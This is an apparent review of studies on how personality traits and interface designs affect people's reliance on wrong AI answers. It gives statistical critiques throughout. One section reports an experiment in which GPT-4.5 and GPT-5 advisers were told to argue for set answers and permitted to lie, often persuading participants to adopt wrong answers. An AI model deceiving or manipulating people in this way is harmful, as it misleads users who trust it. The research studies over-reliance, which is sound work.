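People high in need for cognition used the chat less and did better when the AI was wrong. But once they had consulted it, they were not significantly less likely to follow a wrong answer (*p* = .41). The 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.36 to 1.51, so the result is compatible with a strong protective effect, no effect, or a moderate increase in the risk of following a wrong answer. The five-item scale may also not have captured the whole trait.

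Fluid intelligence differed in that it clearly predicted rejecting wrong answers after seeing them, while its link with using the chat was uncertain. The result for need for closure (*p* = .036) is weaker evidence, because only one of the three tests for that trait was significant and Shaw and Nave didn't include the scale in their later studies.

Trust in AI had the largest odds ratio for following wrong answers. However, people rated their trust after the puzzles, so relying on the assistant seven times may have raised someone's rating. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier studies in which a general propensity to trust did not predict how much people relied on AI. Its own experiment instead tests whether trust after one problem predicts reliance on the next. Some of the link between trust and following wrong answers may therefore reflect people's experience during the task more than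 a lasting trait.

### Avoiding the chat is not the same as checking it

People who consult the AI less often can adopt considerably fewer wrong answers, even if they don't examine its answers more closely. When the AI was wrong, the average odds of using the chat were 1.12 (.528/.472). For people one standard deviation above average in need for cognition, multiplying these odds by 0.65 gives 0.73, or a 42% chance of using it. If they then follow wrong answers at the usual rate of 79.8%, they adopt 34% of all the wrong answers, compared with 42% for the average person.

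| | Use the chat | Follow a wrong answer once consulted | Wrong answers adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average person | 53% | 80% | 42% |
| High need for cognition, less consulting only | 42% | 80% | 34% |
| High need for cognition, also using the 0.74 estimate | 42% | 75% | 31% |

The uncertain estimate for following wrong answers would lower the figure by only another 3 points. (These odds ratios describe individuals, and percentages for a whole group change somewhat less, so the real differences are probably a little smaller.)

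People who use the chat less avoid some mistakes but also miss right answers, as Rob does to a greater degree. The average person adopted about 50% of the right answers on offer (.544 × .927). If the odds of consulting the chat are multiplied by 0.65, this falls to 41%. The gap between the shares of right and wrong answers adopted narrows only from 8 percentage points to 7.

Someone who enjoys puzzles has a good reason to keep the chat closed and solve them alone, so people who do this aren't necessarily being careless. But preferring to think for oneself is different from habitually checking AI answers, and it protects people less against wrong answers at work if their employer expects everyone to use the AI.

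### Better scrutiny or better puzzle-solving?

Less consulting can't explain the whole advantage in accuracy. Suppose people who consult a wrong AI answer correctly 15% of the time and those who don't are right 50% of the time, which roughly fits the Study 1 results. Reducing consultation from 53% to 42% would raise accuracy from 31.5% to about 35%, but the odds ratio of 1.86 implies about 46%. The rest must come from solving problems better, rejecting more wrong answers or both.

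Part of the explanation is probably skill at the puzzles, which came from the Cognitive Reflection Test. People high in need for cognition tend to do a little better on that test even without AI, and someone who can work out that the answer is 5 minutes will get the puzzle right even if the AI answers 100. Need for cognition may partly reflect skill at these puzzles, which would make it a poor guide to who checks answers about tenancy law.

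The traits Shaw and Nave measured were weakly correlated with one another (between −.19 and .18), so need for cognition wasn't simply a proxy for scores on their intelligence test. But that two-minute test doesn't measure everything that helps people answer a trick question. A better comparison would use the 121 people who worked without AI. If need for cognition raised their odds of a correct answer by the same factor of 1.86, the advantage would have little to do with how people treat AI.

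### Thirty seconds per puzzle

Study 2 tested 485 people, some in the laboratory and some online. About half had 30 seconds for each puzzle. Without AI, the time limit reduced accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%, but both groups used the chat about half the time. Even people without a time limit followed 80.3% of the chat's right answers and 74.6% of its wrong ones.

Need for cognition again did not significantly predict whether people followed the AI after consulting it (odds ratio about 0.84, *p* = .16), and time pressure did not significantly change this relationship. The link between need for cognition and consulting the AI was weaker than in Study 1 and not significant (*p* = .10). Trust in AI predicted both consulting and following, but fluid intelligence predicted neither.

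Shaw and Nave also compared 315 "AI-Users", who used the chat at least twice, with 170 "Independents", who used it once or never. The AI-Users scored lower on need for cognition, averaging 3.36 against 3.57 for the Independents (*t* = −6.18). But the test has about 2,405 degrees of freedom, and it should have fewer than 485 if each participant is counted once. The analysis seems to have counted each person once for each of the seven puzzles. Correcting for this would shrink the *t*-value to roughly −2.3, which is still significant but much weaker evidence, and closer to the uncertain result from the regression.

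### Paying people and telling them when they are wrong

In Study 3, 450 people solved the puzzles online. Just over half earned $0.20 and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned straight after each puzzle whether they were right. This group overrode 42.3% of the wrong AI answers they consulted, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also followed slightly more of the right answers, 92.2% compared with 87.6%.

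The simple discrimination score was 8 points for the control group (87.6 − 80.0) and 35 for the paid group (92.2 − 57.7). The paid group was therefore better at telling the AI's correct answers from its wrong ones, and didn't just reject more of them. Paid participants also put more effort into the puzzles generally, since their accuracy on a puzzle without AI was 64.2%, compared with 42.4% for the control group.

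The experiment changed payment and feedback together, so it can't show which of them helped. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) suggests that payment may not be enough. It reports that AI advice made people less willing to admit ignorance, even when the advice was wrong and they were rewarded for accuracy.

Study 3 also bears on whether "surrender" is new or is what Chaiken's model calls heuristic processing, with people treating AI as a source that is usually right. Shaw and Nave argue that feedback about errors should weaken such a rule of thumb, yet AI-Users with payment and feedback were still right on 84.8% of puzzles when the AI was right and only 40.6% when it was wrong. However, feedback more than doubled the override rate, as expected if people were relying on a rule of thumb, and seven puzzles may be too few for them to abandon a rule that works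 well elsewhere.

### What changes when the three studies are combined

In the much larger dataset formed by combining the studies, need for cognition does predict what people do after consulting the AI. Shaw and Nave sorted the cases where people consulted the AI and it gave a wrong answer into three outcomes. People adopted the wrong answer in 73.2% of cases, which the researchers counted as surrender. In 19.7%, people rejected it and answered correctly, which counted as offloading. In the remaining 7.1%, they rejected it but gave another wrong answer.

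Each standard deviation of need for cognition multiplied the odds of surrender rather than offloading by 0.46 (interval 0.33 to 0.64). The multiplier was 0.37 for fluid intelligence and 4.36 for trust. The result for need for cognition is compatible with Study 1, whose wide interval includes 0.46. This result is the best evidence in the three studies that people who enjoy thinking resist wrong answers they have seen.

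The study's definition of offloading makes the result harder to interpret. Only people who solved the puzzle counted as offloading, so someone who rightly distrusted the AI but couldn't find the answer counted as neither offloading nor surrendering. The comparison therefore reflects puzzle-solving as well as scrutiny. Someone who ignored the AI and used their own solution would also count as offloading, although they had delegated nothing.

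Another combined analysis measured how much people's accuracy depended on whether the AI was right. The odds of a correct answer were 16 times as high when the AI was right as when it was wrong. Each additional standard deviation of need for cognition multiplied that ratio by 0.83, which lowers 16 to about 13. The factor was 0.69 for fluid intelligence and 2.81 for trust. A smaller ratio doesn't show that people scrutinized the AI's answers, because someone who never opens the chat is also equally accurate either way.

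### An adviser that is wrong every time

Researchers can partly separate people's own ability from their response to AI by asking for an answer before the AI gives one. Jones, Wong and colleagues did this in four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026). Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser and answered those again.

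The adviser was usually GPT-4.5 or GPT-5, with instructions to argue for a particular answer and permission to lie. On the first four questions, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. The table shows how many people adopted its answer to the fifth question.

| Experiment | People | Told the correct answers? | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong |
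|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | 128 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, conversation | 106 | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3, conversation | 97 | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4, AI adviser | 140 | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4, human adviser | 123 | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

Without feedback, an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row was about as persuasive as one that had always been right. In Experiment 3 it was slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not significant. With feedback, people became more cautious, which suggests that feedback also accounted for much of the effect in Shaw and Nave's third study.

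The percentages depend heavily on how sure people were at the start. In Experiments 1 and 2, the fifth question was one they had little confidence in, so Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance in Experiment 1. In Experiment 3, it was the question each person had answered correctly with the most confidence, and only about 3% would have switched by chance. In another version of Experiment 3, people got a one-line hint instead of a conversation. The hints persuaded 17% of people, compared with 42% for the conversations.

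People's opinions of the adviser didn't match their behaviour very well. In Experiment 1, participants who had the consistently wrong adviser rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, but 61% still adopted its final answer.

### Need for cognition and resistance to persuasion

The first three experiments included a questionnaire on susceptibility to persuasion, with need for cognition as one of its ten parts. Each standard deviation increase in need for cognition was associated with a 3.9 percentage point lower chance of being persuaded. This was the clearest result among the ten parts, but it narrowly missed significance after correction for testing all of them (*p* = .054). The corresponding result for changes in confidence, 3.6 points, remained significant after the correction (*p* = .009).

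This analysis accounted for people's initial confidence and whether the adviser was arguing for the truth. That makes puzzle-solving ability a less likely explanation than in Shaw and Nave's studies, though people who enjoy thinking may still have had better reasons for their initial answers. The effect is modest, at about four fewer changes of mind per 100 disagreements.

The result combines responses to true and false advice, so it shows resistance to persuasion, not an ability to tell true advice from false. A person who keeps a wrong answer after hearing a correct explanation counts as resisting persuasion. The result would show better scrutiny only if need for cognition reduced persuasion by false arguments more than by true ones.

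The wording of the questionnaire may have added to the effect. All the need for cognition items describe a dislike of thinking, so people who tend to agree with any statement will seem to have little need for cognition, and they might also readily agree with an adviser. But a tendency to agree would also affect other parts of the questionnaire, such as premeditation, so it can't easily explain why need for cognition was a better predictor than those parts.

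People who rated themselves more expert in physics, logic or probability gave more accurate initial answers but were no harder to persuade. Confidence in the particular answer mattered more. Jones and colleagues estimate that the AI was more persuasive when arguing for the truth than for a falsehood, by about 1 percentage point when people were 50% confident and about 17 points when they were 90% confident. This fits Sperber and colleagues' idea that listeners become more alert when a claim clashes with what they already believe.

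### Experiments with the Big Five and actively open-minded thinking

Personality scales can predict reliance on AI only if some people consistently rely on it more than others. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) describes an experiment that tested for such stable differences. In it, 316 participants, most of them with AI help, prescribed medicines to fictional aliens by following logical rules. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20%.

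Overreliance was fairly stable over the 20-minute task. Judging from the reported statistics, about two thirds of the people in the more reliant half during the first ten minutes were still in that half during the last ten. Some of this stability may come from the task format, since some people always saw the AI's recommendation before answering and others saw it only afterwards.

The researchers measured the Big Five with 12 items and need for cognition with four, but no trait significantly predicted overreliance. Need for cognition (*p* = .10) and neuroticism (*p* = .07) came closest to significance. Among participants with no time limit, those who scored high on either trait tended to overrely less. If those *p*-values are right, the published correlations of −.31 and −.28 must be wrong, because they would be highly significant in a group of 138 people. The *p*-values correspond to correlations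 of about −.14 and −.15. Effects of that size would be plausible, but the study can't establish them. The researchers suggest that the game-like task may have motivated even people who don't usually enjoy thinking.

In *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024), people made a decision and could change it after seeing AI advice. Openness was the only Big Five trait with a reported link to behaviour, with more open people relying on the advice less (*p* = .035). Judging by the other effects in the same model, each point of openness lowered the chance of a change by about 4 percentage points. If the tests of the five traits are independent, there is about a 23% chance that at least one will reach *p* < .05 by luck. As with need for cognition, relying less on advice in general doesn't necessarily mean judging it better.

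In *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024), conscientious people rated AI predictions as less valid, reliable and useful, while the other four Big Five traits and cognitive style had no significant effect. The result for conscientiousness agrees with the survey in which conscientious people were less tolerant of AI errors, but it concerns their opinion of the predictions rather than how they used them.

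Ghosh and colleagues ran the most relevant experiment on actively open-minded thinking, using five AI-written plans and drafts, three of which followed from a faulty plan. Their regression seems to show that more open-minded people judged the AI's work less accurately (odds ratio 0.72). This would be surprising, because the trait predicted better judgement of headlines in two studies by Hubeny and colleagues.

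But the regression contradicts the experiment's raw results. People judged the faulty plans and drafts less accurately than the sound ones, whereas the regression shows the reverse. It also ranks the four versions of the interface in exactly the opposite order. The simplest explanation is that the regression predicted mistakes instead of correct judgements. If so, open-minded people were more accurate, and the weak positive result for need for cognition would become a weak negative one. Neither result counts as evidence until someone reruns the analysis.

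Another result from the experiment doesn't have this problem. People rated whether each plan and draft was ready to use, and then rated it again. In most versions of the interface, they answered some further questions between the two ratings. Open-minded people were less likely to change their rating (odds ratio 0.60), which is surprising because they say they value changing their minds. They may have looked more carefully the first time, or they may have been less willing to change their minds than their questionnaire answers suggested.

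### Puzzles, outside sources and realistic error rates

Most of these tasks favour people who like to think. Cognitive Reflection Test puzzles and the rules for treating an alien contain all the information needed to find the right answer. But thinking alone will not answer the tenant's question, because the colleague has to look up how much notice the law requires.

The experiments on puzzles and persuasion deliberately prevented participants from checking information elsewhere. Shaw and Nave told their online participants not to use outside help, and Jones and colleagues excluded 25 people across their four experiments who admitted consulting other sources. This was reasonable, because people could otherwise have looked up the answers, but it meant that neither team measured verification. The restriction may also hide the main strength of actively open-minded people, who did better in the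 experiment by Haran and colleagues because they gathered more information.

The error rate was also far higher than in ordinary use. Shaw and Nave's assistant was wrong about half the time, and some of the advisers in the persuasion experiments were wrong every time. These models needed special instructions to fail so often, and newer ones have since replaced them. Researchers choose high error rates because, if an assistant were wrong 5% of the time, someone solving seven puzzles would usually see no wrong answers.

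The AI's error rate determines whether relying on it is a mistake. In Study 1, people averaged about 51% correct with an assistant that was right half the time, compared with 45.8% without one. If they behaved the same way with an assistant that was right 95% of the time, they would average 69%. In Study 2, the AI-Users without time pressure got 80.0% right when the AI was correct and 20.4% when it was wrong, while the Independents got 51.5% right. At those rates, the AI-Users would outscore the Independents if the assistant were right more than about 52% of the time, and would score 77% if it were right 95% of the time.

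People high in need for cognition might then do worse on such puzzles if all they did was consult the AI less. They would do better only if their own solutions were good enough, or if they consulted the AI and caught its rare mistakes. Those mistakes might be harder to catch than in the experiments, because people have little reason to keep checking after a long run of correct answers.

Real mistakes can also be smaller than a wrong final answer. When GPT-5 argued for a correct answer in Experiment 4, it made a false statement in 4.8% of the conversations. Nearly half of these were about whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if shrunk to the same size. GPT-5 reached the right conclusion but overstated Mount Everest's height by a factor of about four. A participant who accepted its answer would have scored a point for accuracy but come away with a false belief about the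 mountain's height.

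## Experiments that add explanations or prompts to think

Designers have tried to make people more careful with AI by adding explanations of how it reached its answer, or by making users do something before they can accept the answer. Both approaches require extra effort from users to be of benefit. These interfaces may therefore work best for people who enjoy thinking, while those who most need help may skip the explanation or click past the prompt.

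### Ways to interrupt a quick decision

Cognitive forcing functions come from medicine. Doctors often miss a diagnosis because they settle on an answer too quickly, even though they know enough to get it right. A hospital might therefore give them a checklist, make them pause before committing themselves, or ask them to rule out an alternative. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, adapted the idea to AI advice and tested three designs:

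- Update: people answer on their own, then see the AI's answer and can change theirs.
- Wait: people see a message that the AI is processing the image, and its answer appears after 30 seconds.
- On demand: people see the AI's answer only if they click a button.

Other designers ask users questions about the answer itself, such as what the AI must have assumed. These designs differ in how much thinking they require. The colleague with the tenancy question could wait out a 30-second delay without thinking about it, but the update design would require him to give his own answer for the notice period before seeing the chatbot's "one month".

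### Finding the carbohydrates

Buçinca and colleagues showed 199 Americans photographs of meals. For each meal, people had to remove the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. They chose each ingredient from a list of about ten. A simulated AI made suggestions, but for a quarter of the meals it suggested removing the wrong ingredient.

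The researchers compared the three forcing designs with two designs that only added explanations. One showed the AI's suggestion immediately, with estimates of the carbohydrates saved and the similarity in flavour. The other also showed the AI's confidence level when it was low. Some people did the task without AI.

The table covers the choice of which ingredient to remove. The figures for wrong AI answers come from the paper. Those for right answers are approximate because they are calculated from the paper's overall averages.

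| Need for cognition | Design | Right AI answers accepted | Wrong AI answers accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Explanation only | 72% | 64% | 8 points |
| Everyone | Forcing function | 67% | 48% | 19 points |
| High | Explanation only | 85% | 77% | 8 points |
| High | Forcing function | 81% | 57% | 24 points |
| Low | Explanation only | 57% | 50% | 7 points |
| Low | Forcing function | 50% | 37% | 13 points |

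The AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so the small fall in how often people accepted its right answers roughly cancelled out the larger fall in how often they accepted its wrong ones. People removed the right ingredient from 57% of all meals with a forcing function and 56% with explanations alone.

Forcing functions helped when the AI was wrong. On those meals, people found the right ingredient 27% of the time with forcing functions, compared with 8% with only explanations. People working without AI found it 49% of the time, so forcing functions recovered a little under half of the lost accuracy. None of the three designs was significantly better than the others.

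### Do prompts widen the gap between people?

A public-health campaign can improve everyone's health and still widen the health gap between rich and poor if richer people are better placed to follow the advice. Buçinca and colleagues checked their own designs for this effect, called intervention-generated inequality. They measured need for cognition with four items, split people at the median, and treated the high scorers as the group that already had an advantage. High scorers did better at the task as a whole, choosing both the right ingredient and the best replacement 44% of the time, compared with 23% for low scorers.

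The researchers concluded that forcing functions helped people high in need for cognition more than people low in it. Acceptance of wrong answers fell by 20 percentage points among high scorers, which was statistically significant, and by 13 points among low scorers, which was not. But the conclusion depends on whether the two falls differ from each other, and the gap between them was only 7 points. Judging from the published test statistics, the standard error of that gap is about 11 points, so the true gap could be anywhere from 28 points in favour of high scorers to 14 points in favour of low scorers.

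The evidence is a little stronger for the whole task. When the AI was wrong, high scorers got both choices right 2% of the time with explanations and 11% with a forcing function, while low scorers did so 3% and about 6% of the time. The difference between the two groups' gains is still only about 1.4 standard errors. Reliably detecting a 7-point gap with the same design would have required well over 3,000 people.

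Forcing functions also helped low scorers, who found the right ingredient on 26% of the meals where the AI was wrong, up from 9%. This gain was significant and almost as large as the one among high scorers (from 8% to 29%). The evidence that forcing functions help people who dislike thinking is therefore stronger than the evidence that they help these people less than others.

With explanations alone, high scorers accepted more of the AI's wrong answers than low scorers did (77% against 50%). But when low scorers rejected a wrong answer, they usually made a different mistake. On 38% of the meals where the AI was wrong, they removed an ingredient that was neither the AI's choice nor the right one, compared with 16% for high scorers. They also accepted fewer right answers, and the two groups' discrimination scores were nearly the same. Low scorers' lower acceptance of wrong answers is therefore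 not evidence that they were more careful, even though it seems to contradict Shaw and Nave's finding that people high in need for cognition surrender less.

Splitting people at the median also loses information, because it treats someone just above the median the same as someone at the very top. If scores follow a bell curve, the split shrinks a correlation to about 80% of its size (√(2/π) = .80), which reduces precision as much as discarding over a third of the participants.

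People high in need for cognition liked the forcing functions less than the plain explanations. They rated their wish to use the system often at 3.44 out of 5, compared with 3.75 for the plain explanations, and they also trusted the AI less. Low scorers' ratings hardly changed. The result is surprising for people who enjoy mental effort, but they may dislike being told when to think. Buçinca and colleagues suggest giving stricter prompts to people with low need for cognition, who might benefit more from them and be less bothered by them.

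### Making an answer cheaper to check

Designers can also reduce the effort that checking takes. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people accept wrong answers partly because checking isn't worth the trouble, and that they weigh its costs and benefits without necessarily being aware of it. In a simple version of this idea, a person checks an answer when

*q* × *B* > *C*

where *q* is the chance that the answer is wrong, *B* is the benefit of correcting it and *C* is the cost of checking. If an AI is wrong 20% of the time and a correct answer earns 50 cents, checking is worth up to 10 cents of effort. If a correct answer earns 1 cent, it is worth a fifth of a cent. For people who enjoy thinking, *C* is lower, and for an interesting problem it may even be negative.

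Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account with mazes. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only the AI's choice, while others also saw its route drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who followed it could find the mistake.

In the first study, with 340 people, the drawn route reduced overreliance in the largest mazes but not in small or medium-sized ones. Solving the largest mazes alone would have taken much more work than following the route. In a second study, people who got the route as a list of directions ("left, up, right…") accepted more wrong answers than those who saw it drawn. When the researchers coloured the route blue after it crossed a wall, none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong answer.

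In the fourth study, the same people accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer earned 50 cents rather than 1 cent. They didn't learn during these trials whether they were right, so pay can make people more careful even without the feedback that Shaw and Nave combined with it.

If people weigh the effort of checking in this way, need for cognition should matter most when checking takes moderate effort, because almost everyone will check when it is trivial and almost nobody will when it is exhausting. The researchers had predicted that the effect of explanations in the largest mazes would depend on need for cognition, but they found no good evidence of this (estimate 0.35 on the model's scale, 95% interval −0.76 to 1.49). They suggest that these mazes were so hard that even people who like thinking relied on the AI.

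In the medium-sized mazes, however, the higher people's need for cognition, the less difference the drawn route made to how often they accepted wrong answers. This fits the idea that people who enjoy thinking check anyway, while others check only when it is easy. If so, making answers easier to check could narrow the gap that forcing functions may widen. But the researchers hadn't planned this analysis and ran it after the planned one had failed, so the result is more a reason to run another experiment than a finding to rely on.

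The maze explanations were also unusually helpful because they always exposed the AI's mistakes. A chatbot that gets the notice period wrong may explain its answer just as smoothly as when it is right. Showing the relevant passage of tenancy law next to the answer would be a more realistic way to make checking easier, and the colleague who wouldn't have looked it up might at least glance at it.

### Four kinds of explanation and a loan

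Researchers can explain an AI's decision in several ways, and some might suit reluctant thinkers better than others. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users’ decisions*, compared four of them. They asked 288 people to accept or reject loan applications, each described by 11 attributes such as income. One group worked without AI, and another saw the AI's recommendation, its confidence and its general accuracy. The other groups also saw one of these explanations:

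- Examples: the three most similar earlier applications.
- Features: a chart of how strongly each attribute counted for or against the loan.
- Rules: an if-then rule that covered the application.
- Counterfactuals: changes to the application that would have reversed the AI's decision.

After a practice round with feedback, people decided on eight applications, and the AI was right about five of them. No kind of explanation improved accuracy by the study's strict standard. Counterfactual explanations came closest, although people found them harder to understand than the feature charts. The AI's stated confidence had a clearer effect, as people followed its recommendation much more often when its confidence was high.

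Cau and Spano measured need for cognition with the six-item scale and found no difference in accuracy between high and low scorers (*p* = .78). The odds ratio was about 1.03, with an interval from 0.85 to 1.25. If low scorers were right half the time, high scorers would have been right between 46% and 56% of the time, so the study rules out a large difference but not a modest one. High scorers didn't find the task easier either. Using the full range of scores instead of a median split didn't change the results.

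Both groups also said they used the applicant's details most, the explanation second and the AI's recommendation and confidence least. Cau and Spano had expected low scorers to pay more attention to the recommendation than to the explanation, which takes longer to read. People may not know what swayed them, but there is no sign here that low scorers ignored the explanations.

The accuracy comparison pooled loans on which the AI was right with those on which it was wrong. Participants high in need for cognition may have rejected more of the AI's wrong recommendations but also more of its right ones, in which case the effects on accuracy would have partly cancelled out. Cau and Spano themselves suggest that the task was too complex and unfamiliar for need for cognition to make a difference. Most participants knew little about loans.

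The type of mistake may matter just as much. A route through a wall is visibly wrong, but a mistaken loan recommendation can look exactly like a good one. If nothing on the screen reveals the mistake, even someone who enjoys thinking can miss it after studying the application carefully.

Earlier results are mixed as well. Cau and Spano describe nutrition experiments in which people high in need for cognition learned more from explanations, and a music recommendation study in which explanations made low scorers more confident in their playlists and high scorers less confident. But they cite recent studies of job applications, paintings and exercise advice in which the trait did not reliably predict how well people performed, even when the interface included a forcing function. Need for cognition seems to affect how people respond to explanations in some tasks, but nobody has yet shown which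 tasks.

### Questions about an AI's plan

Many AI systems now write a plan before starting a long task, so that users can correct misunderstandings early. Ghosh and colleagues tested whether questions about the plan make people review the work more carefully. In July and August 2025, they recruited 214 people in the UK and the US. Participants reviewed plans and drafts that GPT-4o had written for five tasks. They all saw the same plans and drafts, and each error in a plan carried over into the draft.

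| Task | Planted error |
|---|---|
| Notice about library improvements | None |
| Report on reviews of an app | A step that emphasised the positives, although many reviews were negative |
| Persuasive essay | None |
| Tidier minutes of a council meeting | An essential step was missing |
| Short summary of a news article | Irrelevant extra steps |

The 45 people in the Assumptions group chose a step in the plan and said what the AI had assumed in proposing it, picking from suggested answers or writing their own. The 50 in the What-if group chose the most important step and described what would happen if it failed or changed. Another 59 people answered both sets of questions, and 60 just clicked a "Proceed" button. Everyone rated how ready the work was before and after this stage, then wrote feedback on it. The researchers counted a judgement as accurate if the feedback identified the planted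 error or, for sound work, didn't claim there was one.

The Assumptions group judged the work most accurately and accepted the fewest faulty drafts, while the What-if group accepted the most. These two groups differed significantly, but in the simple comparisons neither differed significantly from the people who only clicked "Proceed". People who answered both sets of questions rated them as most helpful, although they judged the work no more accurately than the Assumptions group. As in the nutrition task, people's ratings of a prompt were a poor guide to how well it worked.

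Interviews with 12 other people suggest why the two kinds of question had different effects. Several said that looking for assumptions gave them a place to start, and it helped one person notice that the AI had assumed access to information it didn't have. Some found the What-if questions more work, and one person said these questions interrupted their train of thought.

Ghosh and colleagues also tested whether the prompts worked better for some people than for others. They let the effect of each prompt in their model vary with participants' traits and experience of AI. This didn't significantly improve the model's fit for accuracy (*p* = .27) or for who changed their ratings (*p* = .08). So there was no clear sign of unequal benefits, though 45 to 60 people per group is too few to rule them out.

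### Did open-minded people judge the plans worse?

In the regression by Ghosh and colleagues, open-mindedness had an odds ratio of 0.72 (interval from 0.60 to 0.86). As the previous section explained, the regression probably predicted mistakes instead of correct judgements, so open-minded people probably judged the work more accurately. That would fit the weak positive correlation (.20) between the trait and self-reported critical thinking about AI. If the regression did predict correct judgements, the two results would conflict.

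Comparing the regression's estimates with what people actually did shows how complete the reversal is.

| Group | Rank by actual accuracy | "Accuracy" estimated by the regression |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | 1 (best) | 33% |
| Both | 2 | 42% |
| No questions | 3 | 52% |
| What-if | 4 (worst) | 58% |

Adjusting for differences between people could reorder the groups, but it can't explain why the regression also reverses the results for faulty and sound drafts, since the same people judged both. The paper's appendix presents the Assumptions group's 33% as evidence that they made fewer mistakes, but presents the 0.72 for open-mindedness as evidence that open-minded people made more. Both figures come from the same model, so the two readings can't both be right.

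Reversing the outcome gives an odds ratio of 1/0.72, or 1.39, for correct judgements. If people with average scores were right half the time, people one step higher on the scale would be right 58% of the time.

A mistake in scoring the questionnaire could also have reversed the result. Eight of the 13 statements should be reverse-scored, but the published questionnaire marks only the last of the eight. An open-minded person who answers 5 to the five favourable statements and 2 to the eight unfavourable ones should average 5.0. If only the last unfavourable answer is reversed, she averages 3.4, and a closed-minded person could easily score higher.

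The 12 interviewees averaged 4.67 out of 6. Under the faulty scoring, they could hardly have averaged that much without agreeing with many of the closed-minded statements. The scoring was therefore probably correct, with the marks just left out of the appendix, and the reversed outcome remains the more likely problem.

The link between open-mindedness and accuracy in this experiment is unlikely to be due to chance. The interval implies a *p*-value of about .0003, or about .003 after allowing for ten tests (five personal characteristics and two outcomes). These figures don't establish the direction of the link.

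### If the published direction is right

Open-minded people might be too charitable to the AI. Someone who makes a point of considering other views could see the plan to emphasise positive reviews as reasonable and not flag it as an error. If so, open-minded people would miss more planted errors but raise fewer false alarms about sound drafts.

Open-minded people might also have been too critical. People who look for evidence against a claim may find something to improve in any draft, and the researchers had said they might pay a bonus for good feedback. If so, open-minded people would raise more false alarms than others but would not miss more errors.

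The published results can't separate these possibilities. Ghosh and colleagues report missed errors and false alarms for each version of the interface, but not for people with different trait scores, and their regression combines both kinds of mistake. Even if open-minded people were more accurate, some of that accuracy may have come from general suspicion. Three of the five drafts were faulty, so someone who called every draft faulty would have been right more often than someone who approved them all.

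The link with open-mindedness might also disappear with a different set of drafts, because one or two of them could be responsible for most of it. The tasks varied, each planted error was of a different kind, and people could reasonably disagree about whether some of the extra steps in the news summary were a problem. These differences can't create the link by themselves, since everyone saw the same drafts.

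Need for cognition had an odds ratio of 1.21 in the same regression (*p* = .07), which would mean slightly more mistakes if the outcome is reversed. This estimate compares people with the same level of open-mindedness, so it may better reflect the effect of enjoying thought without being willing to revise one's views. It is too uncertain to support a firm conclusion, and it does not support the idea that need for cognition makes people better reviewers of AI's work.

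### What a replication would need

The easiest step would be to rerun the existing regression with the outcome clearly labelled, and to analyse the three faulty drafts separately from the two sound ones. This would take about an afternoon with the original data, and would show whether open-minded people missed fewer errors, raised fewer false alarms or both.

A new experiment would need more drafts. With three faulty drafts and two sound ones, a person's discrimination score depends heavily on luck. If each person reviewed 20 short drafts, half of them faulty, researchers could estimate discrimination much better and check that the result didn't depend on one or two errors. They would also need to check beforehand that independent experts agree on which drafts are faulty, and have the feedback coded by people who don't know the reviewers' trait scores.

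To find out whether prompts help reluctant thinkers less, researchers would have to plan a test of that difference in advance, use the full range of trait scores and recruit far more than 214 people. They should also let some participants consult outside sources, because the prompts in these experiments all ask people to think harder about what is already on the screen. That would not help the colleague who needs to look up the tenancy law.

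## Whether people who report checking judge AI answers better

People who say they check AI answers may not be better at spotting the wrong ones. In Lau and colleagues' sixth study, 191 people completed the Critical Thinking in AI Use scale and then a fact-checking task. High scorers did somewhat better on the task, but checking may not be the main reason.

### Twelve statements and four kinds of link

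Participants clicked a button to ask a GPT-4o chatbot for "a statement supported by a verifiable source". The researchers had prepared all 12 statements, six true and six false. One false statement was that George Mallory reached the summit of Everest in 1922, and one true statement was that sharks are older than trees. Participants marked each statement Correct, Incorrect or Unsure, and the chatbot didn't tell them whether they were right.

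The statements came with different kinds of source link, randomly matched to statements for each person.

| Source link | Example for the Everest statement | True statements | False statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | An article about Everest on a university website | 3 | 3 |
| Irrelevant | A general page on the same website | 1 | 1 |
| Broken | A page that fails to load | 1 | 1 |
| None | Nothing to click | 1 | 1 |

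Half the statements were false, so someone who believed them all and someone who rejected them all would both score 50%, and general distrust of AI couldn't be mistaken for good judgement. But "Unsure" counted as a mistake, so someone who always admitted to not knowing would score 0%.

The marking could also penalise a careful checker. One statement counted as true calls the Stockton and Darlington Railway, opened in 1825, the first public railway. It was the first public railway to use steam locomotives, but the horse-drawn Surrey Iron Railway had opened to the public in 1803. A participant who found this out and marked the statement Incorrect would have lost a point.

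### What the scale predicted

After the task, participants said how many of the statements they had verified, from 0 (none) to 4 (all), and which methods they had used. The table shows the change in each outcome for each extra point on this scale, and the share of the variance explained.

| Outcome | Whole scale | Variance explained | Verification part only | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
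| Reported checking (0 to 4) | +0.28 | 2% | +0.32 | 4% |
| Number of methods (0 to 4) | +0.15 | 3% | +0.18 | 7% |
| Accuracy, all 12 statements | +6.9 points | 6% | +6.6 points | 8% |
| Accuracy with a relevant link | +3.5 points (not significant) | 1% | +4.7 points | 3% |
| Accuracy without a usable link | +10.3 points | 8% | +8.4 points | 8% |

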